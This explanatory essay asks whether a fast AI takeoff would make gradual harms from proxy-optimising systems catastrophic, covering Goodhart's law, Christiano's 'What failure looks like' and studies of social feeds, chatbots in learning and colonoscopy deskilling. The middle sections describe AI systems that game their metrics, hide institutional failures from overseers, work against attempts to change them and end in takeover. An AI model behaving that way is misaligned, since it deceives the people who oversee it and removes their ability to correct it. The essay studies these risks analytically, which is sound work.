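# Would a fast AI takeoff turn gradual social harms into a catastrophe?

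## What does it mean to say that a fast AI takeoff would amplify slow social harms?

The claim that a fast AI takeoff would amplify slow social harms means that very rapid AI progress would turn damage that societies can now notice and repair into a catastrophe from which they could not recover. Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI might pass from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The slow harms are those that critics attribute to many everyday systems that work by raising a number, such as the time people spend on social media feeds, the approval ratings of chatbots, or the savings of offices that run automated decision tools. Critics say such systems gradually wear down people's thinking and the institutions people rely on.

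### A feed that gains time

In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), for example, its finance chief, Susan Li, reported that time spent on Instagram had grown by double digits worldwide in a year, largely because of better recommendations. The growth presumably came from many small changes, since Meta's largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels, the app's short videos, raised the number of sessions by 0.15 percent. Li took the accompanying rise in reshares and time spent as a strong sign that the app was matching people with the right content.

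Now suppose that the same users find it a little harder each year to read anything long, and trust what they see a little less. The time-spent figure could still keep rising. Li's inference from time to good matching may still be right in many cases, but there is evidence that what people engage with can differ from what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they compared the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement ranking would have shown with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The ranking picked tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the tweets vary), and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users did not prefer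 the political tweets it picked. The study did not measure lost attention or lost trust, so those losses remain a supposition in the Instagram case.

In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described the company's current recommendation systems as "primitive compared to what will be possible soon". US watch time for Reels had already risen by more than 30 percent in a year. But if the systems improved tenfold in a year, watch time could not rise tenfold for someone who already watches three hours a day, because that would take 30 hours. The improvement would have to affect people in other ways, perhaps through videos that a model generates for one viewer, which Zuckerberg also expects, or through assistants that take over more of a person's reading and deciding.

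A system that is ten times better also doesn't have to do more harm. A model that understands content and people more deeply could serve their considered wishes better, and Instagram already lets users tune their recommendations with written instructions. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they valued, angry and hostile content fell, though the new ranking may also have favoured views the users already held. The harm therefore depends a good deal on which metric the added ability is used to raise.

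### The terms of the claim

An *optimised system* is a machine, firm or agency that someone steers to raise a measured quantity. Instagram's ranking model and the company that runs it are both examples. The *proxy* is the measured quantity, which stands in for what people want. Time spent on Instagram, for example, stands in for enjoyment or usefulness. A *gradual harm* is damage that builds up over months or years in small steps, none of them a disaster by itself. A step can also be small because its harm is spread over many people. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, worries more about a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people, a few dollars each, than about a single failure that costs billions.

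A fast *takeoff* lasts from a few months to about two years, and a slow one takes many years or decades. Carlini, however, uses the term for days or weeks, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes a rapid takeoff as years of progress in months or weeks. The first definition suits a discussion of gradual harms better, because they need at least some months to build up. Most writers propose that a fast takeoff would happen through an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve their own successors.

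The word that needs most care is *catastrophe*. In ordinary speech a war or a financial crash qualifies. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and "catastrophe" here means this unless the text says otherwise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three outcomes that meet the standard:

- every human being dies;
- civilisation collapses and the survivors permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable one;
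- humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, possibly while people stay alive and prosperous.

The most plausible outcome of weakened judgement and institutions is that people could lose their influence, so the amplification claim can be taken seriously without imagining a recommendation feed killing everyone. For this outcome to occur, people must lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Depending on machines or temporarily handing decisions over is not enough.

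Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, observes that researchers also usually use recoverability to distinguish "social" from "existential" risks. Social risks are limited in scope, and societies can recover from them. The amplification claim amounts to saying that speed could turn a social harm into an existential one.

### Five steps

No single author sets out the whole claim. Put together from several literatures, it runs as follows:

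1. Optimised systems cause gradual harm, because the proxy they raise differs from what people want.
2. The harm grows as the systems become more capable and as people use them more.
3. Correction takes time, since people must notice the harm, agree on its cause and change something.
4. A fast takeoff makes the harm grow faster than people can correct it.
5. Past some point nobody can undo the loss, and the loss is large enough to be a catastrophe.

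*Response lag* is the time from the start of a harm to effective action against it. Part of that lag can take years, as it did in Meta's dispute with the US states. TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* (2026) dates the case to 2023, when 29 states alleged that Meta had built infinite scroll, notifications and recommendation algorithms to keep children on its apps for as long as possible. Kovac (2026), in *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*, puts the filing in 2021. The parties settled on 26 August 2026. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, with a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Even if the case began in 2023, about three years passed between the complaint and the remedy, and the practices were older than the complaint. Part of the money also depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting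 limits, since teenagers tend to move to another app when one restricts them.

A three-year lawsuit is a tolerable delay if the apps of 2026 resemble those of 2023. But in an intelligence explosion, the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half under favourable assumptions, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* At that pace, three years would bring thirty years of progress at today's rate, and the court would be ruling on products that had long since disappeared.

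*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a simple notation for this worry. Let C_AI(t) be what AI systems can consequentially do at time t, and C_control(t) the capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand and restrain them. The gap between them is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

and it widens whenever the first quantity grows faster than the second. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so nobody can yet plot G. A widening gap does not establish a catastrophe either. Safeguards may start with a comfortable margin and keep enough of it, and a gap that never changes may have been unsafe from the beginning. Getting from the fourth step to the fifth therefore takes a further argument, about what people lose while the gap is open and why they could not win it back later.

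All five steps must hold for the conclusion to follow, so the claim as a whole is less likely to be true than any single step. If each step had a four-in-five chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) similarly breaks a more familiar danger, "catastrophe after a fast takeoff", into six conditions, in which an AI system gains knowledge, turns the knowledge into control and competence, and someone or something then misuses them. People who disagree about such a chain disagree about which steps are plausible. Someone can accept everything the critics of social media say, which mainly concerns the first two steps, and still reject the amplification claim at the fifth.

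### Sooner, larger or permanent

"Amplify" can mean at least three things, which an invented example can distinguish. Suppose optimised systems reduce a society's public trust by one point a year on a 100-point scale, and effective correction begins after four years. The society loses four points, then slowly regains them. Now suppose a takeoff multiplies the rate of harm by ten.

*The same harm arrives sooner.* If correction also becomes ten times faster, it begins after about five months, when the society has again lost four points. The damage is no greater, but people have less time to prepare.

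*More harm arrives in total.* If courts, schools and parliaments still need four years to respond, trust falls forty points before anything stops the decline. This is much worse, but if trust can still grow back, the society recovers, perhaps after a generation.

*Recoverable harm becomes unrecoverable.* Suppose a society can no longer repair itself once it has lost more than thirty points, perhaps because repair requires people to believe the officials, journalists and scientists they have stopped believing. Such a society could recover from the loss of four points but not from the loss of forty.

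Only this last reading gives the full claim. Write h for the yearly harm, T for the response lag, k for the factor by which a takeoff speeds the harm up, and M for the most that a society can lose and still recover. If the lag stays the same, the amplification claim is true when

h × T < M < k × h × T.

The left half of the inequality means that people would correct the harm in time without a takeoff, and the right half means that with one they would not. The left half fails if h × T already exceeds M. Slow harm then leads to catastrophe even without a takeoff, and speed only brings the date forward. Two examples are Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock breaks it, and the "gradual disempowerment" of Kulveit and colleagues, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them. The right half fails if k × h × T stays below M. The takeoff then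 makes things worse, possibly far worse, but people eventually put them right.

The factor k measures how much the harm speeds up, not how much AI research speeds up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that capability could advance quickly inside laboratories while *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into actual use, stays slow. In that case k would remain close to one for ordinary users for some time. Conversely, modest improvements that everyone adopts at once could raise k without any takeoff.

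The limit M is harder still, because lasting damage and permanent damage look alike for a long time. A randomised trial on X gives a mild example of an effect that seems to outlast its cause. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved political opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.12 of a standard deviation on a combined index. Switching it off for people who already had it produced no comparable movement back, partly because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after it is gone. This suggests that removing a system need not remove its effects. But a change of political opinion is not in itself a harm,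 and the trial found no significant effect on wellbeing or on hostility between parties. The effect is also far from irreversible, since anyone in the trial could have unfollowed those accounts in a minute.

Chan and colleagues come closest to endorsing the claim. They warn that capabilities could outgrow society's capacity to steer and adapt, but they have cyberattacks, engineered viruses and job losses in mind more than worn-down attention. Carlini thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely but concedes that, if one happens, the case for tackling everyday harms first no longer holds. Others reject parts of the claim. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, and *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues the arguments of sceptics who see no path to a sudden takeoff and expect society to have time to observe, debate and respond.

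## Why would a system that hits its target harm the people it serves?

A system can hit its target and still harm people because the target is only a proxy for what they want, and pursuing the proxy too hard can break the link between the two. This is known as Goodhart's law, often stated as when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control something.

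The first step of the amplification claim applies this law. According to that step, optimised systems cause gradual harm because their proxy differs from what people want. But a measure can stop being informative without making anyone worse off. Much of the theory since 2018 is about when it does make people worse off.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, some of which can do much more damage than others.

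The mildest kind of failure is *regressional*. Suppose the proxy equals the real goal plus random noise. The top scorers will then be partly good and partly lucky, so they tend to fall short of their scores. If goal and noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a video that scores two points above average on the proxy will typically be one point above average in what viewers wanted. Manheim and Garrabrant think this happens with any inexact measure. The video is still better than average, though, and in this simple model, selecting more strictly on the proxy keeps producing better videos.

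In the *extremal* variant, selecting for a measure pushes it into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Their example is wind speed, which depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. Similarly, time spent on an app might track enjoyment quite well among people who use it for half an hour a day, but hardly at all among people who use it for six hours.

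The *causal* variant arises when someone acts on the measure itself. A teacher who drills exam technique raises test scores more than learning, and a teacher who alters the grades raises scores without any learning. In the *adversarial* variant, other people with their own goals respond to the target. A common example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. People bred cobras to collect the bounty, and the country ended up with more of them. Creators who work out what a feed's ranking rewards would be responding to a target in the same way.

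Manheim and Garrabrant add that these effects matter more as more power goes into optimising the proxy. A takeoff would presumably affect the extremal variant most, because it would push systems far outside the range in which anyone had checked the proxy.

### From useless to harmful

*Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2025), a repost of an essay by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, proposes a *strong version* of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a proxy leaves the real goal worse off than not optimising at all. Standardised tests, for example, encourage schools to teach test-taking at the expense of broader skills, which can make overall education worse. Sohl-Dickstein compares this to overfitting, in which a model trained too long on its examples keeps improving on them while getting worse on new cases. He thinks the pattern holds almost everywhere.

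Optimising an imperfect proxy may not always cause harm. *Constructing Goodhart*, a post on formalising Goodhart's law, points out that it is surprisingly hard to build a model in which optimising a nearly right proxy is worse than not optimising. If the error is just random noise, more optimisation usually still helps.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's Law, with an Application to Value Alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between goal and measure is very large, which is called the tail of the gap. For example, a company might test a million versions of a feed and keep the top scorer, where each score is the feed's real value to users plus an error. If huge errors are much rarer than huge real values, the winner will probably be a good feed. But if a few versions score enormously well because they keep compulsive users scrolling all night, one of those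 will win, and testing ten million versions makes this more likely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is merely useless for the real goal and strong when it does damage. Users end up worse off than with a feed picked at random only if the versions with the largest errors also tend to be bad ones, as in this example.

### What the target leaves out

A proxy can also fail without noise, because it omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose target covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.

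Their example is a content platform whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Total value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with five of each attribute. The designers target revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. As a machine maximises the sum of those two, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. It ends at 14.1, with about seven of each targeted attribute and none of the others. The same pattern occurs with any other pair of targets.

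Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. As long as some resources still go to an omitted attribute, the machine could raise its score by moving them to a targeted one, so the process has not settled.

The harm from neglecting an unmeasured good depends on whether the measured good can replace it. Suppose a system divides 100 units of effort between a measured good, m, and an unmeasured good, u. Let the value to people first be √m + √u, so that each good is worth having by itself. An even split gives √50 + √50, or about 14.1, while putting everything into m gives √100, or 10. If the total effort doubles and all of it still goes to m, the value is √200, or about 14.1 again. Further growth leaves people better off than they were under the original even split, although an even split of the doubled effort would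 have given them 20.

If the value is instead √(m·u), each good is worthless without the other. News might be like this, with m as the number of articles and u as their accuracy. Splitting 100 units of effort evenly gives a value of 50. Putting all the effort into m gives zero, however large the budget.

Real systems seldom strip the neglected good to nothing at once. More plausibly, a more capable system has more to spend and also steers more tightly towards its target. Suppose the budget doubles at each step while the share left for u falls to a tenth:

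| Budget | Units left for u | Value if √m + √u | Value if √(m·u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 12.6 | 30.0 |
| 200 | 2 | 15.5 | 19.9 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 20.6 | 12.6 |

In the third column, the benefit of growth outweighs the harm from neglect. In the last column, each gain in capability makes people worse off, because u shrinks by a larger factor than m grows. So the second step of the amplification claim, that harm grows with capability, depends on what kind of good the proxy omits. Independent judgement and trust seem more like accuracy in the news example, since it is hard to see how any amount of content could compensate people who cannot tell which of it to believe. But this is an intuition, and the square roots are only convenient choices.

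Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds a similar dependence by correcting Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. They had claimed, in a second theorem, that optimising an incomplete proxy eventually makes things arbitrarily bad, given a technical condition called compactness. Roughly, compactness means that going far enough in any direction either exhausts resources or lowers value below a given level.

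The philosopher Neth objects that the theorem guarantees a loss only if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. In one of his examples, a process that maximises happiness and ignores beauty ends with a total value of about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that started at 6 but a small gain for one that started at 4. He also objects that the condition excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies surely fail in such cases too.

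He proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds if some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. When it holds, a process that keeps maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they are now. In the effort example, if 100 units are split evenly today, Actual Balance holds for √m + √u only while the budget stays below 200 units, but holds for √(m·u) at every budget.

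Neth also stresses that these results concern where the process ends in the long run. Without further assumptions, they imply nothing about how quickly it gets there, which is a large gap for a claim about speed.

### Harm to someone else

The harm discussed so far falls on the people whose goal the proxy stands for, but in Carlini's essay efficiency itself causes the harm, which falls mostly on others.

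Spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a fraudulent message for one particular victim, used to take hours or days of research, so it was profitable only against valuable targets. A language model can do the research in minutes for a small fraction of the cost, and Carlini estimated in March 2025 that models had become 100 times cheaper in three years. Such a model may do exactly what its operator wants and still cause harm, because it removes the expense that used to protect everyone else.

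Surveillance follows the same course. In 1900 a government needed a team to follow a dissident through the streets. By the 1950s one listener could cover many telephone lines, and an AI model can read everything without a human listener. Automation also removes employees who might have refused to do work they thought was wrong, or told a newspaper about it.

Carlini extends the point to ordinary law. Most people break some rule most days, such as by driving slightly too fast, and get away with it because policing is expensive. Enforcing every rule on everyone would be different from the enforcement people have lived with, even if the laws didn't change. This is close to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, since the rules worked tolerably at the levels of enforcement people had tried.

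Carlini's essay is an argument about costs and does not measure net harm. Tools for spam filtering and investigative reporting also get cheaper, and the essay does not establish who gains more.

### Attempts to fix the target

One remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work in their model, provided the proxy always covers the attributes to which total value is currently most and least sensitive and everything else stays constant in the meantime. Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, in which case they would hardly need a proxy.

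Another remedy is to let a machine learn what people want from the choices they make. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out that people choose many things only as means to something else. Someone may open an app every evening only to keep up with friends, and a system that treats opening the app as the goal has mistaken what that person wants. The paper proves, for a small constructed example, that even a slight confusion of means with ends can produce severe misalignment, in which the policy that best satisfies the learned goals serves people's actual goals badly.

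*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) proposes limiting optimisation. It argues that because nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, nobody can calculate how likely extreme gaps between the goal and its proxy are, or predict when further optimisation will start to do harm. It therefore recommends that developers stop early to leave a safety margin, or restrict what a model can represent.

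They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for such systems, because the gap between the proxy and the real goal can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy doesn't constrain. The supporting theorems cover only particular families of probability distributions, so whether the result extends to real AI systems is a matter of judgement. The argument also makes its own remedy of stopping early hard to apply, since people who cannot locate the breaking point will struggle to say when to stop.

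Neth prefers a more relaxed remedy, which he calls "chill optimization". People pursue the best proxy they have, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. They don't need to measure true value, but they must be able to tell whether it is going up or down.

### Losing the ability to notice

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a world in which people gradually lose that ability. Christiano assumes that researchers have failed to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. In Part I, "You get what you measure", no AI system turns against people.

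Christiano argues that a goal is easier to pursue when quick results show what works. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever succeeds. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows success. Similarly, reducing reported crime is already easier than preventing crime, and raising reported life satisfaction is easier than helping someone live well. Machine learning widens these gaps by searching through far more strategies.

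At first people notice when a proxy goes wrong, and they improve it or add restrictions. As the system grows more complex, people can no longer work out the repairs by unaided reasoning, so they hand that job to trial and error too, and again judge the results by something measurable. A police force may end up lowering complaints by suppressing them, and legislation may be optimised to look as if it solves problems. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, so well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a point when everyone agrees that something is.

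Christiano expects these problems to be worse where progress is relatively fast, and he calls fast takeoff a key risk factor. But his scenario depends on AI being widely used, which becomes less likely the faster progress is. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects the same basic problems to arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across society.

The post leaves open why people would not simply put things right later. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, suggests five reasons:

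- each firm or government falls behind if it gives up the systems alone;
- influential people profit from them and lobby against limits;
- the visible figures keep improving, so the harm stays in doubt;
- people lose the skills they would need to replace the machines;
- the systems themselves may work against attempts to change them.

One of Clarke's precedents is the colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe had good reason to sell land for guns, since tribes without them suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, but the sales helped settlers gain power over all the tribes. Another is CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime, which also influences officers' promotion. Clarke reports that in one year recorded crime in New York was down 80 percent, while officers in interviews put the real fall at about 40 percent. People discovered this discrepancy, but Clarke worries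 that they would be less likely to catch a machine-learning system that interfered with its own measurements. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that such systems are easier to inspect than human beings, although a single system that replaced a whole institution might not be easier to inspect than the institution.

Critics have several reasons to doubt the story, one of them historical. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) describes how Dantzig, who in 1947 developed the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the cheapest or best combination under a set of constraints, tried it on his own meals. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. He struck vinegar off the list of foods, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds he settled for a common-sense diet. People usually do try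 a new tool on everything, notice where it gives silly answers and stop using it there. But Dantzig could check each diet before following it, so the precedent is weaker for systems that act without waiting for approval and whose mistakes are less obvious. As Clarke points out, Christiano also seems to assume that AI runs a very large share of the economy, which no earlier technique did.

A more troubling objection is that an AI able to hide a police force's failures from journalists, surveys and courts would need very general reasoning, and so could also understand an instruction to reduce actual crime. It probably could, but it might not be disposed to follow that instruction. Developers choose among systems by results they can check, and a system that only appears to prevent crime may pass the same checks as one that does prevent it. Whether good behaviour on tasks developers can check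 carries over to tasks they can't is an empirical question, and the story depends heavily on it not carrying over.

Carl Shulman, in the comments on the post, doubted that the in-between world would last. He argued that if AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would use them at once to build better-aligned ones and to undo things like click-maximising manipulation. If people had already lost the power to do this, they would soon lose nearly everything else. In the same exchange, Christiano conceded that Part I is misleading about time. In his view, his account, the best-known one of a slow catastrophe, is compatible with quite a fast one. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before explosive growth, so the period in which people lose control might look brief to an onlooker, with a takeover perhaps about a year later.

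If Part I is right, some of the harm it describes should be visible well before AI runs the economy. Clarke offers recommendation algorithms as a possible early case, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks does better if it makes its users more predictable, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm learns to push users towards extremes. This mechanism is coherent and is an example of what Christiano fears, but the incentive alone doesn't show that feeds have actually changed people in this way.

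## What harm to thinking and institutions has been measured?

Experiments have found that people who let a chatbot do their work became somewhat less skilled at working without it, while people who had it explain things became more skilled. Experiments with social media feeds have mostly found little or no effect on political attitudes. Hardly anyone has measured harm to institutions, though many have argued about it.

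A measured harm matters more to the amplification claim if it lasts, if it remains after people stop using the system, and especially if it grows as systems become more capable. Few researchers have set out to test any of these conditions.

### Taking the algorithm away

Researchers have tested Russell's suggestion that feeds push people towards political extremes by switching off the algorithm to see whether people drift back. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 American election, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the apps, but the researchers detected no change in how polarised their views were or how hostile they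 felt to the other party. In a companion experiment, *Like-minded political sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight kinds of political attitude.

These large experiments are evidence against the idea that ranking algorithms are a main cause of polarisation from one month to the next. They are weaker evidence against a slow effect, because many participants had already used Facebook for a decade or more, and the experiments changed only the participants' own feeds. Their friends, newspapers and politicians kept responding to the ordinary feed. The trial on X by Gauthier and colleagues also showed that switching an algorithm off does not always reverse the effects of switching it on.

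Other experiments did change attitudes a little. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) rearranged the X feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing them fewer posts expressing contempt for the other party or for democratic norms warmed their feelings towards that party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left ended up slightly happier and less polarised on policy, but knew less about the news. So at least some effects of a feed seem to ease within a month of people leaving it.

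### Practice with a chatbot

Chatbots are newer, and the experiments on them disagree more. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known learning loss, from a trial with nearly a thousand students practising mathematics at a high school in Turkey. Some had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some had a tutor using the same model with instructions designed to protect learning, and the rest had no AI. The trial ran for four ninety-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

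During practice, a plain chatbot raised students' grades by 48 percent, and an AI tutor instructed to favour hints over answers raised them by 127 percent. When the students then worked without AI, those who had used the plain chatbot got grades 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor's instructions largely prevented this loss.

Using AI can also hurt people's unaided performance within minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) paid Americans to solve fraction problems online for about 15 minutes. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. This group solved 57 percent of the last three problems, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked without AI throughout, and skipped more of them.

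Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was not quite fair. They had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but people with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. In their second experiment, they tested everyone beforehand and kept 585 people. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap of 76 percent against 89. Participants earned no extra money for correct answers in any of the experiments, so some of the drop may reflect annoyance at losing a helpful tool.

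Working professionals can also learn less when they use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such trials, describes one by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz than those without it, and they didn't finish significantly faster.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found instead that students learned more when they were allowed to use AI. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it, and only some could use AI. On a test straight afterwards, which everyone took without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) above the others'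 average of 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 times in 100.

Students with AI broke the test rules more often, which complicates the first result. Excluding those who admitted it lowers the immediate gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

Contractor and Reyes also averaged 14 other experiments on AI and learning and got a gain of 0.19, so harm is not the typical finding. But many such experiments test systems built for teaching, so they probably overstate the benefits of the chatbots most students use. For example, Kestin and colleagues, cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), found that students learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than from active learning in a university physics class. *AI tutoring can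 safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British schools where human tutors checked the AI's messages before students saw them and approved the vast majority unedited. The trial did not measure long-term effects.

### Answers and explanations

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what people ask the chatbot to do. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61 percent of people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as people without AI. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students who had AI write for them handed in essays that were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. When they wrote alone a week later, they had no advantage.

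People chose for themselves how to use AI, so the comparisons could partly reflect differences between the people. Someone who wants only the answer may also care less about the last three problems. Bastani and colleagues avoided this difficulty by deciding which students got the plain chatbot and which got the tutor, so their study is the best evidence that the kind of help matters.

Learning also depends on what students do with the time AI saves. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, but at home a student can use a chatbot to finish the homework early and then go out. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines the consequences using records from an adaptive mathematics programme between 2020 and 2025. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, students did worse on word problems in supervised tests, where they could not use AI, but seemed to do better on the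 same kind of problem when unsupervised.

The most careful part of the analysis uses questions that the programme picked at random, so a change in how it chose questions can't explain the decline. But this part has only 6,698 answers, and it compares periods rather than students who did and didn't use AI. Other things also changed for students in those years.

The evidence on competitive programmers is more mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose records looked more like AI was doing their practice for them improved more slowly. Users who had qualified for elite contests showed no such link. One explanation is that contests where AI is banned select for people who use it to practise more rather than less.

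### Skills not learned and skills lost

In most of these experiments, people failed to learn something rather than losing an ability they already had. A student who let GPT-4 do the exercises can still go back and do them. The experiments also measure a gap after a few sessions, and nobody can convert that gap into a yearly rate of harm without knowing whether it grows, levels off or closes. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the effect would last even for hours.

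*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) is often cited as evidence of a more lasting effect. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), people who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity across brain networks for memory and attention, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some effects lingered when they later wrote without it. The researchers called this "cognitive debt".

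But *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people remained for the last session, which the claim of a lingering effect depends on. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative reading. Lower brain activity while a machine writes the essay is also unsurprising and doesn't by itself imply damage.

Cognitive debt might still reinforce itself. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) proposes a cycle in which students who delegate their thinking become less able to do it, and so need to delegate more. It reports that older students and more experienced users were not automatically more careful, which counts against the hope that people grow out of bad habits. The cycle is a hypothesis, and testing it would require following the same students for years, with some of them using much less AI.

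### Doctors who already had the skill

Better evidence on the loss of an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it in the three months after.

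A fall of six percentage points is serious in cancer screening, and it remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who rely on the software become less attentive without it. But the study was observational, and another result suggests that something else may have happened at the same time. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is also less than before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues think it possible that the doctors' skill had dropped so far that AI made up only part of the loss. Or something else may have lowered detection both with and without the software.

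An obvious possible explanation is that the doctors were busier and were seeing somewhat different patients. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per procedure hardly changed.

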